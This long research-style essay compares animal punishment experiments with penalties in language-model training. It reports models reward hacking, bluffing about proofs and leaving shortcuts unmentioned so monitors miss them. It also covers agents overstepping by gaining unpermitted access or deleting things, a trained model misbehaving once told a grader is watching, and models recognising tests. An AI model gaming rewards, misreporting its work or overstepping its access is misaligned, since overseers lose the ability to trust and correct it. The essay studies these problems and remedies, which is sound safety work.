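A typical update multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability by the response's advantage, so the same score adjusts the probability of both the reasoning and the output. Even if the score depends only on the output, a low score also makes the reasoning before it less likely. As an invented example, suppose a grader subtracts one point whenever the model admits to a shortcut in its final answer. If open reasoning leads to an admission 60 percent of the time and silent reasoning 10 percent of the time, open reasoning loses half a point more on average. Training will then favor silent reasoning, even though the grader scored only the final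 answer.

The other part of the reason is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. An update that makes a phrase less likely in the answer changes weights that the model also uses when it reasons. The more similar the model's internal state is in the two places, the more the change carries over. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood suggests that Claude models do not strongly distinguish the reasoning from the answer and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. Redwood also guesses that ordinary training on outputs has reduced what these models reveal in their reasoning by more than the accidents have.

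Reasoning can also become uninformative when no one penalizes anything about shortcuts. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on tasks where the reward conflicted with the instructions, and they scored only the output. There were three tasks:

- **Length.** The prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward paid only for exceeding it.
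- **Judging.** The model scored two answers that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favored whichever came from a Gemini model over the one from a Claude model.
- **Coding.** The faulty reward paid only for programs that passed at least one test and failed at least one.

For comparison, Yan and Hewitt trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions. These control models met the definition of a hack in 5 percent of their responses on average, compared with 87 percent for the models with faulty rewards. A separate language model read the reasoning and judged whether each trained model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. On the length task, some answers ran to three times the word limit while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

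Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could tell which reward had trained a model. They multiplied the share of the misaligned models' responses that it correctly flagged by the share of the control models' responses that it correctly passed. A perfect monitor would score 1, and coin tosses would score 0.25. The average was 0.17, which suggests that the monitor could learn little from the models' reasoning. A coin would not necessarily be a better monitor, because it would also wrongly flag half of the control models' responses, whereas most of the monitor's errors were missed hacks.

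Yan and Hewitt propose that a model mostly reasons about what its prompt asks for, and that the reward changes what it does regardless. Nothing in these experiments stopped the model from hacking openly, so it wasn't staying silent to escape a penalty. A developer who sees a model hack without mentioning it therefore can't assume that a penalty on the reasoning caused the silence. In Google's case, the comparison run makes that cause more likely.

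The kind of hack may also matter, because a model can exceed a word limit without planning to, whereas recognizing a program's test inputs and printing the expected results usually takes some thought. Redwood makes a related distinction between a model's tendency to write a thought down and its need to do so to complete the task. Redwood expects that training against the reasoning mostly changes the tendency. When Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalized a symbol in text that a small model needed for its task, the model used a close permitted equivalent (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*).

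Yan and Hewitt tested a remedy that does not require the developer to know the hack in advance. They collected responses that had earned a wide range of rewards and asked a language model to infer what led to higher rewards. They kept a description if adding it to an untrained model's prompt raised that model's reward, then trained the model with the description in its input. Monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the model began to name the faulty reward explicitly in its reasoning. This method makes the hacking visible but still rewards it, so developers would still have to repair the task.

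### Misbehavior in situations that training did not cover

A penalty can also miss whole situations. In a 2025 study of reward hacking in production training at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat prompts left misbehavior in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Chat training penalizes bad answers to people's questions, so the penalty covers little beyond that kind of conversation.

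In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to other kinds elsewhere. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview describes this as a possible result of reward hacking. The company had deliberately produced misaligned models in its own research, but small changes to its production training had not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic puts limited weight on this finding because Mythos Preview is much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models in that research.

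A later experiment found a different boundary, between graded tasks and other tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how, in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on a wide range of graded tasks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it in a prompt that its work would be graded, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

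Hacker Opus's behavior therefore depended on whether the situation was graded, whatever the subject of the request. A safety test that looked like an ordinary conversation would have given a reassuring but incomplete result.

When Anthropic employees began using Mythos Preview, the most concerning behavior appeared during complex work inside the company rather than in its tests. Anthropic concluded that gaps in training coverage were an important cause, and thought errors in some training environments had probably contributed.

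The developer responded by adding environments that provoke and penalize several kinds of overreach, such as gaining access the model had not been given or deleting things to get around an obstacle. These environments reward the model only for avoiding the overreach, not for completing the task, because rewarding completion might reinforce a more covert version of the same behavior.

In the earlier example with task scores, a penalty of 1 point for discussing a shortcut left the unmentioned shortcut with the highest total, so training would eventually favor it. Without the task reward, the discussed shortcut scores −1, while the unmentioned shortcut and the honest solution both score 0. The honest solution, which started out four times as likely as the unmentioned shortcut, then extends its lead. The unmentioned shortcut may still become somewhat more common, since nothing penalizes it.

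This protection has limits, because a model also trains in many other environments where completing the task earns reward. If one of those environments has a flaw, a covert shortcut can still be rewarded. Anthropic therefore checks environments for such flaws before training and monitors the episodes afterward. The first check led to numerous repairs but missed some problem environments. When a key part of the monitoring was tested on a set of realistic reward hacks, it caught about 90 percent of them often enough to rate them as severe. When a hack appears, Anthropic tries to repair the faulty score or environment and does not train directly against the monitor.

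Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting as a backup, describing a particular hack as permissible in the training prompt. The model's instructions then allow the shortcut, so rewarding it should be less likely to teach the model to break instructions. This is meant to keep the hacking from spreading into other misbehavior, but it does not remove the hacking itself. Anthropic judged that it had reduced the direct effects of reward hacking in Mythos Preview but not eliminated them.

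Rates of reward hacking now differ widely between developers' models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that records how often AI agents cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 percent. Several other developers' models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had rates of 10 percent or more. Counting what agents do is the right approach, because Google's run shows that a measure based on talk of hacking can improve while the hacking gets worse.

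### Reinforcement without an intention to hide

Training can lead Google's model to stop revealing its shortcuts even if the model doesn't know that someone is reading or want to deceive them. Saying that it learned to "hide" its shortcuts can therefore mislead, because the word suggests both that knowledge and that intent.

At the start, the model already left about one in nine of its hacks unmentioned. Those responses scored higher than the ones that discussed a hack, and the softmax update makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so after enough updates the model leaves out the discussion more often. This can happen without the model representing the penalty, the monitor or the developers who read its reasoning, as long as its responses vary and the score favors one variant.

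Yan and Hewitt's experiments are the best evidence here that models can stay silent about a hack without trying to conceal it. Their monitor took no part in the training, and the models lost no reward by describing a hack openly, yet they still said little about it. They had simply learned to produce rewarded outputs after reasoning that matched the prompt, although a person who broke a rule while talking only about following it would look deceptive.

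Apollo Research has a framework for how training changes a model's traits, and has tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. A trait can be as simple as leaving a topic out of the reasoning, and having one doesn't show that the model has a goal the trait serves.

That question is worth asking about current models, because they can reason about being watched. In a remark that thezvi quotes, Gemini 4 Argon rejected a plan to tamper with a compiler because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. In the experiments on DeepSeek v4 Pro, the model's gaming of tasks likewise depended on its beliefs about oversight. Neither case shows that a model left something out of its reasoning to mislead a reader, but both make it harder to assume that a model never could.

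In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research says he thinks today's models mostly seek reward or a grader's approval and are not covertly pursuing a lasting goal. He adds that a model with such a goal could look identical from the outside to one that is only gaming a test.

Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by telling the model that nobody will read its reasoning. If reinforcement has simply made the discussion rare, the model should leave it out about as often as before. If the model is hiding something from a reader, the discussion should return. The test would be less informative if the model doubted what the researchers told it. It also could not reveal a motive that the model had acted on so often during training that leaving things out had become a habit.

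## When the shift ends at the intended behavior

A penalty is most likely to lead to the intended behavior when the learner already behaves that way sometimes, when doing so earns at least as much reward as any evasion, and when the penalty covers everything the trainer wants gone. In Google's run, the penalty missed shortcuts that the model didn't mention, and those shortcuts probably earned more reward than honest attempts. Other experiments with animals, people and models came closer to meeting these conditions, and some ended at the intended behavior.

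### Punishment with a rewarded alternative

Shredding paper protected Munavi's hungry gerbils from shock but did not feed them. In *Punishment by noise in an alternative response situation*, Herman and Azrin (1964) studied people who earned rewards for a response on a variable-interval schedule and heard a brief noise after every response. The noise suppressed the response more when people could also make a second response that brought no noise.

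This experiment extended an earlier one that used a period without rewards as the punishment. In the earlier experiment, even a mild punishment became completely effective once people could earn the same reward with another response. In a third experiment, patients at a mental hospital could earn rewards with either of two responses, but one was followed by a noise. Every patient shifted to the other response.

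In contrast, the participants Klapes describes kept using an alternative that sometimes cost them money. Each alternative paid on its own schedule, so giving one up meant losing its rewards. Mild punishment seems to work well when the safe alternative can make up for all the rewards the person gives up.

Rats show a similar shift. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, rats learned to press two levers for food. The experimenters then followed every tenth press on one lever with a shock. The rats pressed that lever less and pressed the other more over six sessions. The levers were never available in the same five-minute period, so time freed from the punished lever cannot explain the rise. The rats later pressed the punished lever slightly more again while the shocks continued, perhaps because it still produced food.

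The alternative doesn't have to provide the same reward. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, rats risked punishment when they sought or took cocaine. Rats that could also poke their noses into a hole for sugar were better able to refrain from taking cocaine after limited experience with the drug, and from seeking it even after extensive experience.

The rats with two levers already knew how to press both before the shocks began, so we can't tell from their behavior whether punishment would have led them to an alternative they had never tried.

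### Teaching a replacement in the clinic

Clinicians use the same idea in differential reinforcement of alternative behavior. They reward a chosen replacement for a problem behavior and usually stop rewarding the problem behavior, which psychologists call extinction. In a common version, functional communication training, the replacement is a way of asking for whatever the problem behavior used to obtain. A child who hits people to get attention might learn to ask for it. The replacement serves the same goal, so it resembles a nearest unblocked strategy that the trainer chose.

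Rewarding the replacement behavior is often not enough. *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* describes a study by Hagopian and colleagues of 21 cases of functional communication training. In 11 of them, clinicians at first responded to the problem behavior the same way they responded to asking. None of the 11 reached the goal of a 90 percent reduction. Problem behavior rose by an average of 17.4 percent, though one or two large increases could account for much of that average.

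An animal may keep a well-practiced behavior even when the intended one brings an equal reward. A network may too, because the average on-policy update favors the more common of two outputs with the same above-average score. To replace a common evasion, the trainer may have to raise the reward for the intended behavior above the evasion's, or lower the evasion's reward.

### Side effects and substitute symptoms

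Clinicians can make a problem behavior less rewarding by punishing it, but punishment can have side effects. *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis* lists escape and avoidance, aggression, stress and anxiety. It adds that when punishment stops an unpleasant behavior, the relief rewards the person who punished, who may then punish more often. But the article also cites research by Fontes and Shahan suggesting that side effects may be less widespread than people have believed. Lerman and Vorndran (2002), in *On the status of knowledge for using punishment*, reviewed laboratory and clinical findings and concluded that clinicians needed a better understanding of how punishment works.

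Symptom substitution is a different worry, from psychoanalysis, that if a therapist removes a symptom without treating its cause, a new symptom will appear. In this general form it is hard to test because it doesn't specify which symptom will appear or when, so almost any later problem could count as the new symptom. Dunham had a similar complaint about the two-step theories of punishment.

Functional communication training suggests a version that is easier to test. If a problem behavior was a way to get attention, and treatment provides no other way, the patient still has a reason to look for one. This version predicts that a new problem behavior will also get attention, so a new symptom that doesn't would count against it.

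### When the alternative stops paying

The old behavior may also come back. Psychologists call this resurgence when a previously rewarded behavior returns because a more recently rewarded alternative has stopped earning its reward. In clinics, a patient who has learned to ask for something may ask constantly or when nobody can provide it, so clinicians reward the requests less and less often. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* found that destructive behavior returned in 19 of 25 treatments when clinicians did this.

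Evidence is mixed on whether punishing the old behavior keeps it from returning. *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans* (Okouchi, 2015) reviews two earlier experiments with rats. In both, the rats first pressed a lever for food. The experimenters then stopped the food, shocked some of the rats for pressing, and rewarded a different response. Finally, neither response had any consequence.

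| Experiment | Shock | Alternative response | Length of final test | Return of punished pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawson and Leitenberg (1973) | 0.25 mA | Pressing another lever | 15 sessions | As much as in unpunished rats |
| Kestner and colleagues (2015) | 0.6 mA | Poking with the nose | 5 sessions | In 1 of 5 rats, against 4 of 5 unpunished rats |

The stronger shock may have prevented the return in the second experiment, but the experiments also differed in the alternative response and the length of the test. The groups were small, so even if punishment made no difference, a split at least as uneven as one rat against four would occur about one time in five.

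Okouchi then tested 24 students, in four groups of six. The students touched squares on a screen to earn points worth money. For two of the groups, one sequence of two touches earned 100 points at unpredictable intervals. Later that sequence stopped earning points, while a different sequence began to earn points about every two seconds. One of these two groups also lost 100 points every time they used the old sequence.

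When the new sequence stopped earning points, students went back to the old one. Those who had lost points for using the old sequence went back to it about as much as those for whom it had only stopped earning points. Students who had never earned points for it used it less, so the return wasn't just a matter of students trying everything once the rewards ended.

In all three experiments, the punishment had ended before the final test, so the results provide little evidence about what happens if a trainer stops rewarding the alternative but keeps the penalty.

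Rawson, Leitenberg and colleagues proposed that resurgence occurs because the animal has had little chance to learn that the old response no longer earns a reward. Experimenters usually reward the alternative so generously that the animal switches to it almost at once. When the alternative stops earning rewards, the animal tries the old response again.

Later work points to a remedy that fits this explanation. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* reports an experiment in which the alternative response was rewarded in some sessions and not in others. This eliminated resurgence in two groups of rats and substantially reduced it in a third. Over the whole treatment, these rats made no more of the old responses than rats whose alternative was always rewarded, but they made fewer of the alternative responses.

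Continuing the treatment for longer doesn't seem to help. In *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*, neither longer treatment nor giving smaller rewards for communication from the start appreciably reduced resurgence. The largest reductions came in the groups where the researchers changed the rewards for the target behavior.

### What an honest attempt has to earn

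For models, Bottman and Oblomkov worked out how much the intended behavior has to earn. In their experiments a bluff always earned b, while an honest attempt earned r only if a checker accepted the model's proof. If the checker accepts a share p of the attempts, an attempt earns p · r on average. In a group of sampled answers that contains both, training favors the honest attempts when

p · r > b

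They tested this rule in seven settings, including logic problems, code and school mathematics. In every run where honesty started out earning more reward than bluffing, the model ended up honest on more than 20 percent of the problems that mattered. The model also stayed honest in some runs where honesty started out earning 5 to 7 percent less, because it got better at honest attempts before it would have stopped making them.

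A comparison with a lottery supports this explanation. The lottery rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model's proofs would have passed the checker. Honesty therefore earned the same under both at first, but only the checker rewarded it more often as the proofs improved. The researchers ran nine matched pairs of runs in which honesty started out earning less than bluffing. All nine lottery runs ended in bluffing, while five of the nine runs with the checker stayed honest and two ended in between.

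The same rule explains why a model can stay honest after a reward cut. In the experiment with the larger reward for honesty, training raised the share of valid attempts from 0.66 to 0.77. After the cut, an honest attempt still earned about 7 percent more than a bluff, since 0.77 × 1.39 ≈ 1.07. The students in Okouchi's experiment had no such reason to continue, because their alternative no longer earned any reward.

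Training changed the bluffing models' reports more than their internal representations of whether a conclusion followed from the facts. Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations to detect whether the conclusion followed. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had learned to bluff. Given a random problem where the conclusion followed and another where it didn't, the classifier still ranked the first higher between 92 and 99 percent of the time.

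Rewarding the intended behavior can also overshoot if the training covers only the cases where the old behavior was wrong. On code, the bluff was to call a buggy program correct. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model only on buggy programs, so that "buggy" was always the right verdict, it recognized 92 percent of them after ten steps, compared with 26 percent when the training also included correct programs. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy, although before the training it had judged 80 percent of them correctly.

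These experiments used models with fewer than four billion parameters, and the researchers knew exactly how much a bluff earned. A developer can't make the same calculation for a shortcut that nobody has anticipated.

### Catching more of the cheating

A developer who can detect shortcuts can reduce the reward for them. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two penalties for cheating on programming tasks. One is based on a score from a detector that monitors the model while it generates code, and the other on a score from the model's own report of whether it cheated. The researchers varied the strength of the penalty.

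With a strong enough penalty, about 16 to 18 percent of attempts on new problems were honest solutions that also passed hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 percent under ordinary training. With a weak penalty, the share was 6 percent when the penalty was based on the detector and 12 percent when it was based on self-reports. So when the penalty covered the cheating itself, some of the probability moved to the intended behavior.

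A penalty can stop a model from cheating without making it able to do the task. In longer runs, the model cheated in about 1 percent of attempts under either penalty, and it passed honestly in 21.5 percent with the detector and 16.8 percent with self-reports. More than three quarters of the attempts were neither cheating nor honest passes, so when the model stopped cheating, it mostly failed.

The self-report penalty also fell on honest solutions. The self-reports gave them an average score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from the detector on the same scale, so honest work lost a good deal of reward. Even so, the two penalties did not differ reliably in how many honest solutions they produced. Honest solutions may have kept increasing because the penalty on cheating was larger still.

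### Rewarding models for admitting shortcuts

Developers can't catch every shortcut, so some try to get models to admit taking them. The intended behavior is then a truthful report, whether or not the model did the task properly. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes OpenAI's confession training, in which the model writes a self-report after its main answer and the training rewards the report's honesty separately from the answer.

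Separating the confession reward from the task reward removes the reason for silence that Google's penalty created. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point for the task, an honest confession earns 1 point, and a denial earns nothing. A model that takes the shortcut and admits it gets 2 points, while one that takes it and denies it gets 1. Admitting the shortcut doesn't lower the task score, but the shortcut still earns its point. Confession training by itself only helps developers find shortcuts, and they still have to remove the reward for them.

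*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehavior. It also raises the concern that, because the same weights produce the answer and the confession, training one could affect the other. The paper's alternative puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights and switches them off while the model writes its main answer.

Training seems to matter, because just asking for a separate report may add little. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* describes an experiment in which a prompt asked the model for a structured record alongside its answer, and the record mirrored the prose. The experiment used only one scenario, in which a model could hide that a tool call was still pending.

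### Teaching openness before the shortcut pays

A model can also learn to mention shortcuts before it learns to depend on them. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. One hint stated that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They fine-tuned one version of the model on reasoning that openly stated when a hint had influenced the answer, trained a second to ignore the hints, and left a third unchanged.

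Reinforcement learning then rewarded all three for giving the hinted wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues measured undetected shortcuts as the share of responses that followed a hint without saying so. The table shows averages over hints not used in the earlier fine-tuning.

| Earlier training | Undetected shortcuts before reinforcement learning | Undetected shortcuts after | Shortcuts mentioned after |
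|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% | 11% |
| To ignore hints | 2.5% | 99% | 1% |
| To state their influence | 6% | 6% | 94% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore hints looked safest. Once the reward favored the hinted answer, ignoring a hint earned nothing, and all three models came to follow the hints at least 99 percent of the time. The model trained to ignore hints had also become less likely to mention them, so it ended up following hints without mentioning them more often than the other two.

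The score depended only on the final answer, so the model lost no reward by stating that a hint had influenced it. This explains why open shortcuts could persist, but not why they rose from 43 percent of the shortcuts to 94 percent. If open and silent shortcuts had earned exactly the same reward, the simple update would have favored the silent ones, which were slightly more common at first. Reasoning about a hint may have made the model follow it more reliably, which would have given open shortcuts a higher average score.

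A later penalty on mentioning hints would again favor silent shortcuts. The model became much easier to monitor, but it still gave the wrong answer almost every time a hint was present. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy on ordinary questions was 63 percent, two points below that of the model without the earlier training.

### Admissions that no one rewards

If the reward doesn't depend on honest reporting, how much of that reporting survives may vary widely between training runs. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to admit when it had failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then ran reinforcement learning 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures.

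Tiny differences could cause this spread. In one test, the researchers restored the same half-trained model ten times and changed only the random sampling from then on. The ten resulting models reported between 11 and 88 percent of their failures. The other seven tests of this kind produced narrower ranges.

Across the 20 runs, the average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68 to 63 percent. Half the runs ended above the starting rate and half below, so the lack of a reward made the outcome unpredictable but didn't consistently push it toward silence.

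Training still discouraged admitting failure, because the admissions came in failed responses, which got low scores. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admissions from this effect in three pairs of runs, admissions rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger experiments did not show that shielding reliably reduced the spread between runs.

These results also weaken the comparison between Google's two runs, because runs with identical scoring can differ greatly in what a model admits. More runs of each kind would show how much of the difference the scoring caused. The problem may be less severe for some models, since Feng and colleagues did not find the same large spread in smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi families.

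Feng and colleagues reduced the spread with a KL penalty that applied only to failed responses in a valid format. Across the 20 small models, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.189 to 0.089, but the models solved somewhat fewer puzzles. With a larger model, the penalty narrowed the spread even more and slightly improved success on the puzzles. The method can only stabilize honest behavior that a model already shows.

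In experiments with code, directly rewarding admissions made them more common as long as the model still sometimes produced them, but could not bring them back once they had disappeared from its samples. This is good evidence that the intended behavior has to occur sometimes for a reward to strengthen it, but it doesn't show how often. To measure that, researchers would have to vary the behavior's starting frequency while keeping the rewards the same.

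### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, which Anthropic uses as a backup against reward hacking, changes the instructions and leaves the faulty training signal alone. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by working only on the visible test. They added a request for such solutions to each training prompt, then tested the model without the request.

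The model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before the training, even though it was trained only on examples of cheating. It could still learn from those examples to write valid code and follow instructions. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the effect didn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

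In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method could separate two habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompts told the model that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used all capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish and almost never used all capitals.

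Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a difference between two log-probabilities under the starting model π₀:

log π₀(y | x, with the instruction) − log π₀(y | x, without it)

This measures how much more likely the instruction makes a response y to a prompt x. Suppose a shortcut has a probability of 1 percent under the ordinary prompt and 50 percent under the instruction. To make the shortcut nearly certain, training has to multiply its probability by about 100 under the ordinary prompt but only by about 2 under the instruction. The smaller change should leave less of the habit once the instruction is removed.

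If this is right, the instructions that best produce the unwanted behavior before training should also work best as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five tests. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the starting model cheat, so the prediction couldn't apply. Wording also had effects that were hard to predict. In an experiment on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

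Developers have to know about a behavior before they can ask for it, so inoculation doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen shortcuts. It can also make a model more obedient to bad requests, as it did in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. They used only supervised fine-tuning on cheating examples fixed in advance, so they didn't test how well the method works when a model discovers its own shortcuts during reinforcement learning.

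A model can still produce the unwanted behavior when given certain prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model to associate unsafe behavior with an invented token that marked a "quarantine" environment. Under an ordinary prompt, the model's misalignment rate was 0.21. It rose to 0.51 when the prompt used the word "quarantine", to 0.43 with "simulation" and to 0.38 with "sandbox". Even a prompt that negated the original instruction often brought out the behavior.

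Inoculating fewer examples may help. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) kept the instruction on examples that mixed wanted and unwanted traits and gave other examples neutral prompts. Averaged across six experiments, the model kept more of the wanted trait and showed less of the unwanted one than when every example had the instruction. But one version of the method made the unwanted trait more common in an experiment on poetic style.

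### Whether the change holds outside a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training models against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. They focused on covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. Covert actions became less common after the training, but the models sometimes recognized they were being tested. They may have become more honest, or better at behaving well in tests.

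The two explanations have different implications for where a penalty needs to apply. If a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, penalizing covert actions in tests may teach it nothing about covert actions elsewhere. It would then be honest in tests and still act covertly in ordinary use, much as Brethower and Reynolds's pigeons pecked less during the stimulus paired with punishment and more during the safe one.

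*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls awareness of being tested a standing problem for behavioral tests of scheming. On one outside benchmark, a judge found signs of this awareness in the written reasoning of ordinary models in 6 to 23 percent of episodes, but in at most 1 percent for a model built to behave differently depending on oversight. The obvious correction, excluding episodes in which a model mentions a test, would have removed almost nothing from this model's results.

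## Differences between animals and networks that limit the comparison

Animals and trained models both tend to replace a penalized behavior with something they already do, but partly for different reasons. Some of the differences make a model more likely than an animal to shift to an unwanted behavior that escapes the penalty, and others make it less likely.

### Behavior that the shock provokes

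Shock can add a behavior as well as suppress one. The gerbils that Munavi shocked for shredding paper began to bite the floor, which the softmax calculation can't predict. It gives most of the lost probability to the most likely alternative, which for these gerbils was eating, and almost none to a behavior that was very rare before the shocks. The calculation would be more accurate if it started from the probabilities after the first few shocks, but researchers have to observe the gerbils to measure those.

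Dunham advised experimenters to use procedures that let them predict which response the shock will add, and to measure that response. He thought the gerbil was a fortunate choice because it reliably bites the floor when shocked, or attacks another gerbil if one is in the chamber.

Provoked behavior can increase over time. Powell and Creer (1969) gave pairs of rats 100 shocks a session for ten days, and the rats attacked each other increasingly often. Dunham attributed this increase to the safe period that follows each shock, as he did with the monkeys' biting. The rats were also maturing during those ten days, so the experiment can't confirm his explanation.

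Behavior that increases under shock may also continue after the shocks stop. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats that got shocks for incorrect responses checked more often. When the shocks stopped, checking returned to its earlier level in most groups but stayed high in sign-trackers, rats that are drawn more to a signal for food than to the place where the food arrives. Checking may help a rat avoid mistakes, so it is less clearly a reaction to shock than biting the floor is.

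Taking away a reward can provoke behavior too. Azrin (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, looked back on experiments in which animals became physically aggressive when a response no longer produced food. A trainer who replaced shocks with the loss of food could still see behavior that had not appeared in baseline sessions.

A gradient penalty adds no such response, because it affects the model only through the weight update. An agent may react to an error message it reads during a task, but that message is part of its input and separate from the penalty. Penalties sometimes make surprising outputs more likely. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, for example, training against "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Those increases come from the same update that makes the penalized output less likely, so a researcher with access to the weights can calculate them.

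This difference makes models more likely than animals to shift to an escape they already use, because the penalty provokes no new behavior that could take up the freed probability. It also makes the shift easier to predict. A developer can sample a model many times before training and look for evasions that already occur, whereas someone who watched the gerbils only before the shocks would have missed the floor biting.

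### Hunger and access to the weights

Shocking a hungry pigeon for pecking doesn't make it less hungry. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, noted that most experiments in which punishment worked only temporarily had given the animal no other way to get its reward, so it had to "take a chance or go hungry". How soon the animal returned to the punished response depended on how hungry it was and how strong the punishment was.

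Punishment may sometimes suppress appetite itself. Solomon describes experiments in which cats and dogs shocked while eating stopped eating permanently, in some cases until they starved. He wondered whether the shocks had eliminated their appetite, but said too little was known to tell. His own preliminary observations suggest that punishment can also stop an animal from eating one food while leaving its appetite intact. Puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets would starve if they had only horsemeat, but they ate pellets eagerly.

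Training can change a network more directly than punishment can change an animal. This point is central to Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". In passages that Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, they compare raising a child to "poking and prodding" at the brain's learning algorithms from outside. Parents can reward and punish a child, but they can't calculate which synapses to change, and the child may do the opposite of what they want. A developer can see every weight in a network and calculate how to change it.

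Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the score, then moves all the weights at once in the directions that improve it. Belrose and Pope argue from this that if an AI had a secret plan to kill people, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* supports part of this argument. It concludes that no part of a network could protect itself from training as long as the gradient can trace that part's effect on the output. So if a tendency to take shortcuts lowers the score, the update can weaken that tendency as well as the penalized shortcut. A trainer cannot similarly use shocks to reduce a pigeon's hunger.

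The strongest reply is that the gradient reflects only what affects the score. Mikhail Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, argues that a capable AI could score well in training with any of a wide range of goals. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well, with no pressure to change the goal. Samin was writing about superintelligent systems, but the reply also applies to a simple shortcut that still earns a reward.

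Suppose a model first chooses whether to take a shortcut and then whether to mention it. A shortcut scores 1 point, honest attempts average h, and mentioning a shortcut costs c. If the model mentions a share m of its shortcuts, a shortcut earns 1 − c · m on average. Training pushes the first choice toward shortcuts whenever

1 − c · m > h

In Google's run, the model mentioned 88.8 percent of its shortcuts at the start. If honest attempts earned 0.5, any penalty below about 0.56 would reinforce shortcuts from the first update, while also teaching the model to mention them less. A penalty of 1 would at first discourage shortcuts, whether mentioned or not. Once the model left more than half of them unmentioned, shortcuts would earn more than honest attempts, and the penalty would no longer discourage them.

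These scores are invented, but they illustrate how access to the weights can help or hurt. The gradient can remove a model's tendency to take shortcuts when the penalty covers the shortcut itself or the shortcut no longer earns any reward. When the penalty covers only talk about shortcuts, the gradient can strengthen that tendency, whereas a punished pigeon simply stays hungry.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, says that many attempts to use knowledge of those workings during training fail because they work against what gradient descent is teaching the model. A developer would face this problem when suppressing an internal sign of cheating while the task still rewards cheating.

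Byrnes accepts that developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a language model, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain. But he says it might take decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" rather than "banana", and he thinks neither fact alone should settle how worried people are. He also limits the argument to systems trained much like current language models. A person can keep a secret desire for years without their brain overwriting it, and Byrnes expects some future AI to learn by similar, cruder methods. Belrose replies that the argument applies wherever developers optimize a system's weights directly.

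Byrnes also thinks people are kind mostly because of drives they were born with, and much less because their parents rewarded and punished them. If so, the success of punishment in raising children is poor evidence about what penalties alone can do to a network, which has no such drives unless training produces them.

### Whether a trained model seeks reward

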